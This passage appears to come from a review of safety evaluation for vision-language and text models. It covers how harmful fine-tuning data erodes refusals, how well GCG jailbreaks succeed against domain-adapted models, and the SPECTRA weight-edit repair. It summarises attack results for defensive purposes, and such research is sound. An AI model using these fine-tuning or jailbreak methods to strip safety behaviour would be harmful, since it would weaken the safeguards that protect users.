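The VLM results are mixed. VCD made LLaVA less resistant to jailbreaks, as the theory would predict, but RLAIF-7B was more resistant. SafeGRPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B's safety scores and left its POPE score almost unchanged, at 88.2% compared with 87.4% before. Reducing hallucination and improving safety can therefore conflict, but they don't always, so developers need to test for harmful answers after training against hallucination and for hallucination after safety training.

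### Later training can undo the safety gains

A model that passes every test may not stay safe if someone trains it again. Gulati and Raval trained Gemma3-4B for one epoch on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racially biased questions and answers. They tested it on 250 ordinary questions about everyday photographs and 150 ordinary text prompts. A judge model rated how harmful or prejudiced each answer was from 0 to 100, and only the worst of three answers to each question counted.

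The original model scored 1.4 on the questions with photographs. After training with a rank-8 adapter, it scored 39.1 on those questions but only 1.2 on text prompts, so a text-only test would have missed the problem. At rank 128, the damage also appeared on text prompts.

The paper's result for a small share of harmful data is less certain, because the score it reports for a rank-128 adapter trained on 10% harmful data (39.12 ± 1.51) is identical to its score for a rank-8 adapter trained on 100% harmful data. One of the figures may be a copying error.

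Repairing the model afterwards only partly worked. Gulati and Raval retrained the rank-128 model on about 2,000 safe examples from another dataset, which lowered its score from 70.7 to 40.8. Pushing its activations away from the harmful direction lowered the score to 50.4 at best, and the same push at a different layer had almost no effect. A developer who still has the earlier weights would do better to restore them and clean the new data.

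These training examples were deliberately harmful, so the experiment doesn't show how ordinary customisation, such as training on medical scans, would affect a VLM. Lee, Kim and colleagues' earlier result is closer to that case, because visual tuning greatly increased harmful answers even after they had filtered the data. The results for text models also suggest some risk, since harmless commonsense training raised Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers from under 1% to 9% with ordinary SFT and to 3% with LoRA. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even minimal fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data can substantially weaken refusal in text models.

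Simple harm tests can miss this kind of weakness. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested public versions of Llama-2 and Gemma-2 that others had adapted to medicine, law or finance. The Llama-2 model for law answered none of 100 plainly harmful requests, but GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's weights, succeeded against it 66% of the time. The main tables compare these models before and after the paper's safety repair but omit the original chat models, so they don't show how much of the weakness came from the adaptation.

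The repair, called SPECTRA, needs no training. It computes a refusal direction, r, as the difference between the original model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It then changes a weight matrix W in the adapted model to

W′ = W + s · r rᵀ W̃

where W̃ is the part of W most active on harmful prompts and s sets the strength. The change strengthens the refusal signal when the input resembles a harmful request and should have little effect otherwise.

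SPECTRA worked best on the Gemma-2 model for finance. The success rate of GCG attacks fell from 66% to 1%, and the share of harmful finance requests the model answered fell from 72% to 7%. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes/no reading questions, fell from 91% to 86%. SPECTRA worked less well on Llama-2, where GCG attacks still succeeded 43% of the time on the law model and 47% on the finance model. False refusals rose by at most 1.3 points, but Chhabra and colleagues measured them on ordinary instructions, which are less likely to provoke a refusal than harmless requests that look harmful.

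The SPECTRA experiments used only text models. A refusal direction computed from text prompts might have little effect when the harmful content is in the image, since VLMs seem to base their refusals mainly on text. A developer who tries SPECTRA on a VLM should therefore also compute the direction from image-text prompts and compare the results.

Developers should repeat the tests after any further training, even if the data look harmless. The harm tests should include pictures as well as text, and at least one automated attack as well as plain requests. Developers should also compare the new model with the version that first passed, as well as with the one before it. If they accept a loss of 2 points in each round, the model can lose 10 points over five rounds without failing any comparison with the previous version.

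A full evaluation after every small update may cost too much. A fixed set of 200 harmful image requests and 200 harmless look-alikes would quickly reveal a large change, and developers could keep the full set of tests for releases. Developers who release a model's weights can't run these checks on other people's versions, but they can publish the test set and the original scores so that whoever trains the model next can run them.
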